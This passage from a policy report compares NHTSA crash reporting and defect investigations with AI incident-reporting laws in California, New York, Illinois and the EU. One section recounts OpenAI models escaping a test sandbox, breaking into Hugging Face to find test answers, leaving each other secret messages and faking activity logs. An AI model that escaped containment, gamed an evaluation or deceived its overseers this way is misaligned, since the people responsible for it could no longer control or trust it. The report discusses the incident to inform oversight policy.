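These matches show that a system was on shortly before or during the crash, but not that it was steering at the moment of impact or that it caused the crash. Because the software version is redacted, readers often cannot tell whether the car was running FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system. The narrative might contain the answers, or at least Tesla's account.

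NHTSA can read the unredacted text and follow up leads in it, but the redactions prevent other people from checking whether it has missed any. IIHS wants the agency to forbid companies to redact entire narratives, and questions why they withhold road names that other crash databases include. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments, but that it would keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims to see whether it could release more.

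Publishing the narratives would not make them neutral, because the companies write them. Jang instructed a language model to work out from the points of contact which vehicle had hit the other. The form's damage fields indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model reached that conclusion from the narrative in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how the operators framed events.

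A company's account of a crash matters most when the worst part comes after the first impact. Teoh and colleagues mention a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian after a collision with another vehicle had thrown the person into its path. They count it as one of two crashes that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. Companies describe what happened after impact in the report's narrative field. If the narrative of such a crash stopped when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, it would include the other driver's role but omit the dragging, which was the robotaxi's own most serious failure.

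Some commenters asked for independent verification of the reports. NHTSA declined, because checking them first would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, and investigates some crashes itself.

### Tesla's late reports

A crash report cannot serve as a lead until the defects office receives it. In August 2025 the office opened an audit, AQ25002, after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. The order required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025; Claims Journal, 2025).

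NHTSA followed up on the explanation in September with a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The agency listed about 120 reports and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash, since the reporting deadline is counted from that date. It also asked about crashes that owners had told Tesla about in complaints or warranty claims but that Tesla might never have reported.

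In October, a revised version of *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) added a question about why Tesla had not reported a collision that killed four people. A newspaper had described the crash, which Tesla attributed to a drunk driver. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had finished searching "older data" from sources that had failed to identify crashes as intended. In the letters, NHTSA asks for explanations and does not conclude that Tesla broke the rules. Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to answer, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

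The visibility investigation illustrates the possible effects of such delays. Tesla reported the fatal crash in that case on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day it began developing an update to the part of FSD that detects poor camera visibility. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. The dates do not prove that the report prompted the update, and NHTSA does not say when Tesla received notice of the crash. But when a defects office learns of a death seven months late, its search for similar crashes is also delayed. One of the seven reports that NHTSA lists in that investigation also appears on the audit's list.

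### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

The reports can support a crash rate when a company detects nearly all its crashes and publishes its mileage. Waymo is the clearest example. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

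Waymo's own researchers have published the most detailed comparisons. Their first study to use the crash reports covered 7.1 million miles and found a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes than for human drivers, and an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed successor, covered 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. The study used the reports to NHTSA for Waymo's crashes, and police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the human benchmarks, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. The largest reduction from the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

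The hardest part of comparing Waymo with human drivers is that people do not report many of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that police never learned of more than half of American crashes in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries. A comparison that ignored this would count nearly every bump involving a Waymo but only some of the human crashes, making Waymo look worse than it is.

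Waymo's researchers have dealt with unreported human crashes in two ways. The first is to add an estimate of them to the reported crashes. Teoh and colleagues consider this reasonable, but point out that it assumes the unreported crashes resemble the minor ones in Waymo's reports. The second is to compare only severe outcomes, such as air bag deployments, which people are more likely to report. This leaves far fewer crashes to analyse.

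The IIHS team tried a third method. They read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known company's name on it. Each decision needed the agreement of two of the three researchers, and all three discussed the cases that lacked it. They then compared the crashes that passed this test, over about 50 million driverless miles, with police-reported crashes in the same cities. They left out freeways because driverless Waymos did not use them at the time.

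Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reported 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The table gives the team's other results, with the injury figure from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and the city figures from ConsumerAffairs (2026).

| Police-reportable crashes per mile | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
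| Waymo hits the car in front | 91% lower |
| Another car hits the Waymo from behind | 40% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

At these rates, the comparison includes only about 64 Waymo crashes. Chance can easily move a count that small by a quarter in either direction, which would put the overall reduction between about 61% and 76%. That range does not account for any errors in judging the narratives. The city figures are even less certain. IIHS cautioned readers about the Austin result, and at least 39 million of the miles came from the other three cities in 2024 alone. The Level 4 reports for the period included no deaths, so the study cannot compare death rates.

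Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its earlier work. The agreement is some evidence for the findings, since IIHS chose its own method for deciding which crashes to count. But the IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo's work, because both take the crashes from Waymo's reports and the miles from Waymo's published figures.

The human side of the IIHS comparison also has weaknesses. The researchers could not break down human-driven miles by time of day or vehicle type, although passenger vehicles account for more than 90% of those miles. The human data includes people driving drunk, tired or distracted, as IIHS's president pointed out in explaining the result, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat than the average in the comparison.

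Waymo's cars are newer than many human drivers' cars, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference in their insurance claims. A study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the latest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Insurance claims also don't depend on which crashes people report to the police, although they have reporting gaps of their own.

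These findings apply to Waymo's cars on the roads and in the years studied, and may not hold for another company's robotaxis or for a later version of Waymo's software in a new city. Teoh and colleagues had to leave other companies out of the rate comparison because those companies publish little or no mileage data.

### What can be learned without mileage

Researchers can still ask whether automated vehicles have different kinds of crashes than human drivers do, even without knowing how many miles the automated vehicles drove. Jang compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large among the driverless crashes as among the human ones. The same was true of single-vehicle crashes under most of Jang's definitions.

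Jang also compared how often driverless cars struck other vehicles in rear-end crashes with how often they were struck. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often. For every ten severe rear-end crashes in which another vehicle struck a driverless car, there was about one in which a driverless car struck another vehicle (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.23). The calculation assumes that how often a car gets hit depends mainly on how much it drives. If driverless cars brake so abruptly that people run into them, the low ratio would make them look safer than they are. The IIHS results make that less likely for Waymo, since other vehicles hit its cars from behind less often per mile than they hit human drivers' cars.

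A type of crash can shrink as a share of all crashes because other types grow, so shares need careful interpretation. Studies with different designs can also seem to disagree. Jang discusses a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which found that crashes of automated and driver assistance vehicles were less likely than crashes of human-driven vehicles in most situations, but about twice as likely when turning and five times as likely at dawn or dusk. Jang found relatively few turning crashes, but that finding covers only one kind of turning crash and only driverless cars. The two studies addressed different questions, and Jang does not try to reconcile their results.

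Most of this work depends on reading narratives one by one, which Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable as fleets grow. They had 977 incidents to read from three and a half years, and NHTSA now expects more than five times that many reports every year. A language model can read faster, but Jang's model assigned the right crash type only 74% of the time. IIHS would prefer that companies code the crash type, the damage and the level of automation at impact themselves, using the same categories as NHTSA's other crash databases. NHTSA replied that research is not the order's main goal, though it will consider ways of publishing the data that help the public. It plans to turn the order into a formal regulation, and the comment period on any proposal would give IIHS another chance to ask for mileage data.

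## Incident reporting duties for AI developers

No American law requires AI developers to report failures as broadly as NHTSA requires companies to report crashes. The reporting laws passed by California, New York and Illinois cover only deaths, injuries, catastrophes and one narrow kind of deception by a model. The European Union imposes a broader duty, but its wording lets companies decide much of what they must report.

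### California, New York and Illinois

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

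- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

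A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Under these definitions, a developer need not tell the state that a thief has copied a frontier model's weights unless someone gets hurt.

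The developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, whereas NHTSA requires an update when certain facts about a serious crash change.

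The public can also file reports through the same Cal OES portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Developers' reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish anonymised totals in an annual summary starting in January 2027.

The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still report, but the law sets no fine if they don't. The maximum fine is modest even for large companies. At NHTSA's maximum daily rate, a company could owe as much for filing a single crash report 36 days late.

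Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could alert the state to a dangerous model before anything goes wrong.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it as closer to California's law than earlier drafts were, but with a 72-hour reporting deadline. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. This makes it harder to delay a report by postponing a formal conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the Department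 of Financial Services, which can also write rules. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

In both states, the reporting clock starts later than under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, where an unverified allegation is enough to start it. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. All three states define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*), so any gap in the definition exists in all three.

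### The European duties

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. One applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

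The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

It has no figure comparable to California's 50 people or $1 billion. The law firm adds that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague or undefined.

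A voluntary code of practice adds some detail for companies that sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the relevant commitment. Signatories must submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must include the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. Signatories must also monitor news stories, research papers and incident databases, and give users and downstream developers a way to report problems. On this point the code is stricter than the crash-reporting order, which does not require companies to look for crashes.

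The second duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It would not normally cover an office agent that drafts emails, but it could cover the same agent if an employer used it to rank candidates. Providers will report to national authorities, and were originally due to start in August 2026, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. An amendment has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As adopted in 2024, Article 73 gave providers at most 15 days to report, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure.

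Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* puts the maximum fine for breaking the reporting duty for high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum for providers of general-purpose models.

| | NHTSA crash order | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, models with systemic risk | EU, high-risk systems |
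|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2021 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who reports | Named companies | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Model providers | System providers |
| Trigger | Crash with the system on | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Same as California | Serious incident | Serious incident |
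| Deadline | 5 days or monthly | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | At most 15 days |
| Recipient | NHTSA | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | National authorities |
| What is public | Most fields | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | No routine publication | No routine publication |
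| Maximum penalty | $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### The Hugging Face breach

The first large test of these laws came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped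 the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to the test.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, but state law probably did not require it to. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which rules out three of California's four categories. Arnold and Llerena examined each element of the fourth, which concerns models that deceive their developer. The exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, not to elicit an attack on a real company. It was unclear from public information in July whether the models had deceived OpenAI. The hardest element to satisfy was a "materially increased catastrophic risk", because a break-in with little damage is far less serious than mass casualties.

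A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. The faked logs make the case for deception much stronger than it looked in July, but they don't settle whether there was a catastrophic risk.

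Under this definition, a developer must reach a view on whether the models were deceptive and how much the risk had grown before it has to report anything to officials. But officials themselves would need a detailed report to judge either question. A crash is a far better trigger in this respect, because a company can recognise one without knowing why it happened.

Europe got more information because OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable under the Act, though future incidents like it may not be. One reason for doubt is that Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

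OpenAI has also filed an EU report about agents that hijacked a German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, it is unclear which obligation the company filed it under. The code sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but has no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without demonstrable harm. In a third case, the RubyGems incident, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

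California has not said how many reports it has received. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first annual summary may answer that. OpenAI now wants the law "amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

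### Ordinary failures under the same laws

Most agent failures will be much less dramatic than this. Suppose an agent built on a frontier model makes three mistakes for three different customers. It deletes a company's production database, which costs $2 million to rebuild. It pays $40,000 to a fraudulent supplier without the required approval. It emails 5,000 customer records to a stranger. The first mistake is plausible, since *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

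None of the three incidents would normally require a report in California, New York or Illinois. The database incident cost $2 million, well below the $1 billion threshold, and nobody was hurt. SB 53 mentions theft by a model only as a possible cause of a catastrophe of that size, and its provision on stolen data covers model weights, not customer records. A data-breach law might require the business to disclose the leak, but an AI regulator would not necessarily learn that an agent was responsible. NHTSA's threshold for reporting minor crashes of automated vehicles is $1,000 in property damage, one millionth of California's threshold for AI incidents.

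The leak is the most likely to be reportable in Europe, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Whether the database deletion is reportable depends on whether lost data count as property and whether $2 million is "serious", and the definition settles neither question. The payment probably isn't reportable. The same questions would arise under the duty for high-risk systems, but only if the agent was doing high-risk work at the time.

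Even where a reporting duty exists, it may fall on a company that doesn't know about the incident. If an AI agent deletes a business's database, the business knows within minutes, but the model's developer may never find out, particularly if another company built the scaffold and the business blames that company. Carmakers have the same problem with privately owned cars, but the maker of the whole vehicle is at least an obvious place for owners to complain.

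### What the voluntary databases collect

Outsiders have tried to fill these gaps with public databases. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database accept submissions from anyone, filter them and publish the results. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023, searches the web for news reports and classifies them. These collections are good for learning what kinds of harm occur. Wei and Heim call them good first steps, but find that they lack industry and government support and often omit the information needed to prevent similar incidents.

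A news story usually records what the victim or a bystander could see. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The replies were visible to anyone, but they might have come from bad training data, a hack or a flaw in the model. Ezell and colleagues, citing xAI's statement, report that the cause was a change to the system prompt. If xAI had not disclosed this, a database entry could have described the behaviour accurately without identifying its cause.

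The evidence that would show the cause, such as the agent's reasoning text or the user's browser history, is usually private and sometimes sensitive, and companies rarely volunteer it. The press also selects for novelty and may report an agent's first absurd refund but not the next thousand, so a count of press reports reflects journalists' interests as much as the failure rate.

A regulator can learn of more incidents when several groups who see different ones can all report them. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems captured 91% of them. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated someone else's. For AI agents, the equivalent would be separate channels for developers, deployers,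 security researchers and users. The reports would need a common identifier for the incident and the model version so that the regulator could match reports of the same failure.

### Where to set the threshold

Actual harm is the most familiar trigger for a reporting duty and the easiest to defend, but it comes late. A rule that required reports only after an injury would have missed the Hugging Face breach, and agents that work with files and accounts will seldom injure anyone directly.

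Money lost is easier to measure, and regulators could set the threshold far below $1 billion. But a per-incident threshold would miss a fault that causes many small losses. If an agent overcharges 50,000 customers by $20 each, the total is $1 million, but no single loss reaches even NHTSA's $1,000 threshold. A sensible rule would require developers to add up the losses from the same fault, though they could not always do this at once because they may not yet know that the complaints share a cause.

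An unauthorised action, meaning one that the agent's user, its deployer or the owner of the affected system had not permitted, is a more promising trigger for agents. The developer would not have to wait for harm or work out whether the model was deceptive, and the trigger would cover both the Hugging Face breach and the deleted database. But permission can be ambiguous. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a folder may or may not have authorised it to delete anything. The rule would also need to exclude trivial cases, perhaps by covering only actions that delete data, spend money, disclose confidential information, change access rights or enter someone else's system.

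Some harmful actions are fully authorised. An agent with permission to decide refunds may wrongly refuse thousands of them, so a harm trigger would still be needed alongside this one.

Near misses can reveal a dangerous fault before it does damage, but a legal duty to report them is even harder to design, because the number a company records depends heavily on how closely it watches. If every malicious web page that a filter blocked counted as a near miss, the company with the best filter would file the most reports and look the worst. Aviation relies partly on voluntary reports of near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

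The crash-reporting order already combines thresholds by giving companies five days to report serious crashes and a month to report minor ones. AI developers could similarly report serious harm and break-ins promptly and other consequential unauthorised actions monthly, with a voluntary channel for near misses. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, such as an unexpected capability in hacking or biology. That would cover incidents nobody had thought to list, but a company's lawyer would find it hard to apply under time pressure. This is one reason they want an agency with the power to write and revise detailed rules.

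### How many reports, and per what?

If a widely used agent completes 10 million tasks a day and makes one serious, reportable error in every 100,000, it makes 100 such errors a day. The actual error rate matters a great deal, but nobody outside the AI companies knows it.

| Serious errors per task | Reports per day | Reports per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 3,650 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 36,500 |
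| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 365,000 |

The middle row's 36,500 reports a year come from a single agent and are nearly four times the 9,600 that NHTSA expects annually from the whole industry. NHTSA's estimates imply about two hours of company time per report. At that rate, 36,500 reports would take 73,000 hours and cost roughly $9 million a year, which a leading AI company could afford. The regulator might have more trouble, because if an official spent half an hour on each report, reading them would occupy about ten people full time, without any investigation. The number of reports in the bottom row would require a hundred people.

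These figures also assume that the developer detects every error. As with crashes, poor detection would lower the count without making the agent safer.

Companies could group routine errors by cause and submit totals with a few examples, so a regulator would not need to read a report on each one. They would still report the most serious cases individually. Because companies would decide which errors share a cause, the regulator would have to check some of the underlying cases.

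The regulator would need exposure figures to turn the reports into rates, and a count of tasks would not be enough. If two agents each complete a million tasks and send 50 payments to the wrong account, their error rates per task are identical. But if the first agent made 10,000 payments in total and the second made 500,000, the first misdirected 0.5% of its payments and the second 0.01%.

Counting the opportunities for each kind of failure would work better. The most useful figures would be these:

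- payments, deletions, outgoing messages and other consequential actions, counted separately;
- completed tasks, by broad type of work;
- the version of the model and of the scaffold;
- whether a person had to approve the action first;
- the share of activity that the company logs and checks for errors.

Developers could automatically count many measures of exposure for agents they host, but a deployer may be the only one who knows whether an employee approved a payment. For models that people download and run on their own computers, there may be no company that has the figures. Leaving exposure out at the start, as NHTSA did with mileage, would be a mistake because companies may not have kept the counts if regulators ask for them later.

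### Proposals and objections

Wei and Heim compared nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and medicine. They describe a reporting system by seven choices: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. They find that the system's purpose constrains the other choices. An industry can learn from incidents only if people report them, and people have a reason to keep quiet when the system is meant to punish. Few systems serve both purposes well, so Wei and Heim suggest running separate ones.

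The crash-reporting order partly contradicts this, because NHTSA uses the same reports to spot defects and to open investigations that can end in a recall. This works because reporting is compulsory and a police record or news story may expose a company that fails to report. Such exposure is less likely for AI agent incidents, which makes a separate, protected reporting channel more valuable.

Wei and Heim also discuss a 2024 proposal from Dixon and Frase, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for a "federated" system in which governments, companies and non-profit groups keep their own databases but use one reporting standard. This would suit a technology used in so many industries. A bank and a hospital could keep reporting incidents to their usual regulators, and someone could still notice that their agents had failed in the same way.

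*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The usual objection to wider duties is their burden. SB 53 is meant to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and filling in forms during a break-in takes engineers away from fixing it. Arnold and Llerena answer that most incidents do not need a rapid full report. A company could send a brief notice first and the details once the event is over, or file periodic reports on less urgent matters. They also warn against tying the duty to a company's own risk assessments unless the law sets minimum requirements for those assessments. Without such requirements, the easiest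 way for a company to comply would be to do less assessment.

Privacy is a more serious problem for agents than for cars. A crash report mostly describes a vehicle on a public road, but an agent's records may include a customer's medical questions or an employer's source code. An initial report can usually describe the type of data involved and omit the data itself. The developer would keep the full record in case an investigator asks for it.

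The states handle confidentiality more bluntly, by keeping every individual report from the public. California's legislature justified this by saying that the reports could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. That is plausible for an unpatched security flaw, but much less so for one the company fixed a year ago. Arnold and Llerena argue that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI had described it publicly. Publishing reports after a delay would protect information while it is sensitive and still allow this kind of scrutiny later.

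Companies also fear that their reports could be used as evidence against them. In the United States, they have only a weak constitutional objection, because the Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, although individual employees do. The fear is still reasonable. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general announced an investigation.

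Regulators can reduce developers' fear of reporting without granting immunity. The European Commission's reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Neither protection stops an investigator from using the facts in a report. Otherwise, a company could keep investigators from using the facts of its worst failures by reporting them. Compulsory reporting is fairer in one respect than the present arrangement, in which a developer that volunteers an account faces questions that a silent competitor may avoid.

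## How a defect investigation proceeds

NHTSA's defects office receives more than 6,000 complaints a month, and very few lead to formal investigations. *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports 75,267 complaints in 2019, of which 32,482 needed closer review, and 88 formal investigations. The 88 probably include cases from earlier years, because the office opened only 37 in 2019. It also processed 966 recalls that year, so most recalls never involved a formal investigation.

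The table shows the full process from complaint to court, with NHTSA's current target times for the steps where the agency gives them.

| Step | What the office starts with | Question | Possible outcomes | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Complaints, crash reports, manufacturers' data, news | Is there a pattern that threatens safety? | Drop it, raise it with the manufacturer, or investigate | None |
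| Defect petition | A request from any person | Do the allegations justify an investigation? | Grant or deny | 4 months |
| Preliminary evaluation | A defined fault in a defined set of vehicles | Does the evidence point to an unreasonable risk? | Close, recall or upgrade | 8 months |
| Engineering analysis | The preliminary findings | Do tests and further data confirm it? | Close, recall or recall request | 18 months |
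| Recall request | A review by a panel of agency experts | Will the manufacturer recall the vehicles? | Recall or refusal | None |
| Initial and final decision | The full record and the manufacturer's reply | Does a safety defect exist? | Close or order a recall | None |
| Court | A manufacturer's refusal to obey the order | Can the government prove the defect? | The judge enforces the order or rejects it | None |

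### Screening

Staff read new complaints every day. They discard those about seat upholstery, bicycles or road surfaces, then look for incidents that seem to share a fault. A separate team runs statistical models on the data that manufacturers must submit to find outliers.

An investigator who finds a pattern places it on a risk matrix. One axis is how often the failure happens, on a scale from one to five. The other combines the severity of the likely injury with the chance that a driver would notice something wrong beforehand. In the generic version that NHTSA publishes, a fault that can kill without warning enters the red zone at the second frequency level. An equally deadly fault that gives a clear warning enters it only at the fourth, and a fault that causes only minor injuries never does. Staff use the matrix to rank their work, but it does not determine the outcome of a case. Because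 it gives priority to failures that give no warning, a driving system that stops detecting the road without alerting the driver can rank as urgent even with few reports.

### What it takes to open a case

NHTSA doesn't need a minimum number of complaints to open an investigation. In October 2025 it opened one based on a single news report about a driverless Waymo in Atlanta. The car had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students who were getting off. Nobody was injured, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records one incident and no crashes.

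The office judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, based on its discussions with Waymo and the number of miles the company's cars had driven. The cars had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about two million a week. The case covered an estimated 2,000 cars, all with the same generation of Waymo's driving system.

An investigation can also begin with a petition, which NHTSA must answer. Anyone may petition the agency to decide whether a vehicle has a safety defect, and it must grant or deny the petition within 120 days. If it denies the petition, it has another 45 days to publish its reasons. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes,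 among an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

The evidence that Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones is about as thin as the evidence against Waymo was, but so far NHTSA is only deciding whether to investigate. It has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). If it grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation.

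### What the office can demand from a company

Early in a preliminary evaluation, the investigator sends the manufacturer an information request. The company must answer fully and on time or risk the same daily fines as for a late crash report. If the case advances to an engineering analysis, the office can send more requests, including to the manufacturer's competitors.

NHTSA sent one such letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), to Tesla in July as part of the investigation into how FSD handles poor visibility. It contains 24 numbered requests, many with a dozen or more parts, and Tesla had about six weeks to respond. NHTSA asked for the miles Tesla's cars had driven each month in each driving mode, which companies do not have to supply with their crash reports. For every relevant crash, it also asked for the software version, the alerts the driver received, the video and the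 car's planned path.

Other requests concerned what Tesla knew. NHTSA asked for all internal communications about a company document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it thought relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It asked why a 2024 update had changed a visibility warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also quoted 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate. In one of them, Elon Musk told a user that texting while using FSD was possible depending on the traffic. For each software change related to the suspected defect, Tesla had to say whether it planned a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons.

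In the letter, NHTSA also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train and test the software that detects poor visibility, and how often that software was wrong. It requested ten random examples of each condition that triggers the software. A regulator with similar powers could ask the developer of an AI agent almost the same questions.

### From engineering analysis to court

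During an engineering analysis the office can also test vehicles and parts at NHTSA's research centre, inspect crash scenes and hire outside laboratories. If the evidence shows a safety defect and the manufacturer still has not announced a recall, the office may convene a panel of experts from across the agency. The office then sends a letter requesting a recall.

NHTSA's *Defects*, an older set of slides, describes what happens if a company refuses to conduct a recall. An associate administrator makes an initial decision that a defect exists, NHTSA holds a public meeting, and the head of the agency makes the final decision and can order a recall.

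If the company defies the order, the government has to sue. The court holds a new trial, in which the government must prove the defect and cannot rely on the agency's decision alone.

### How many failures make a defect

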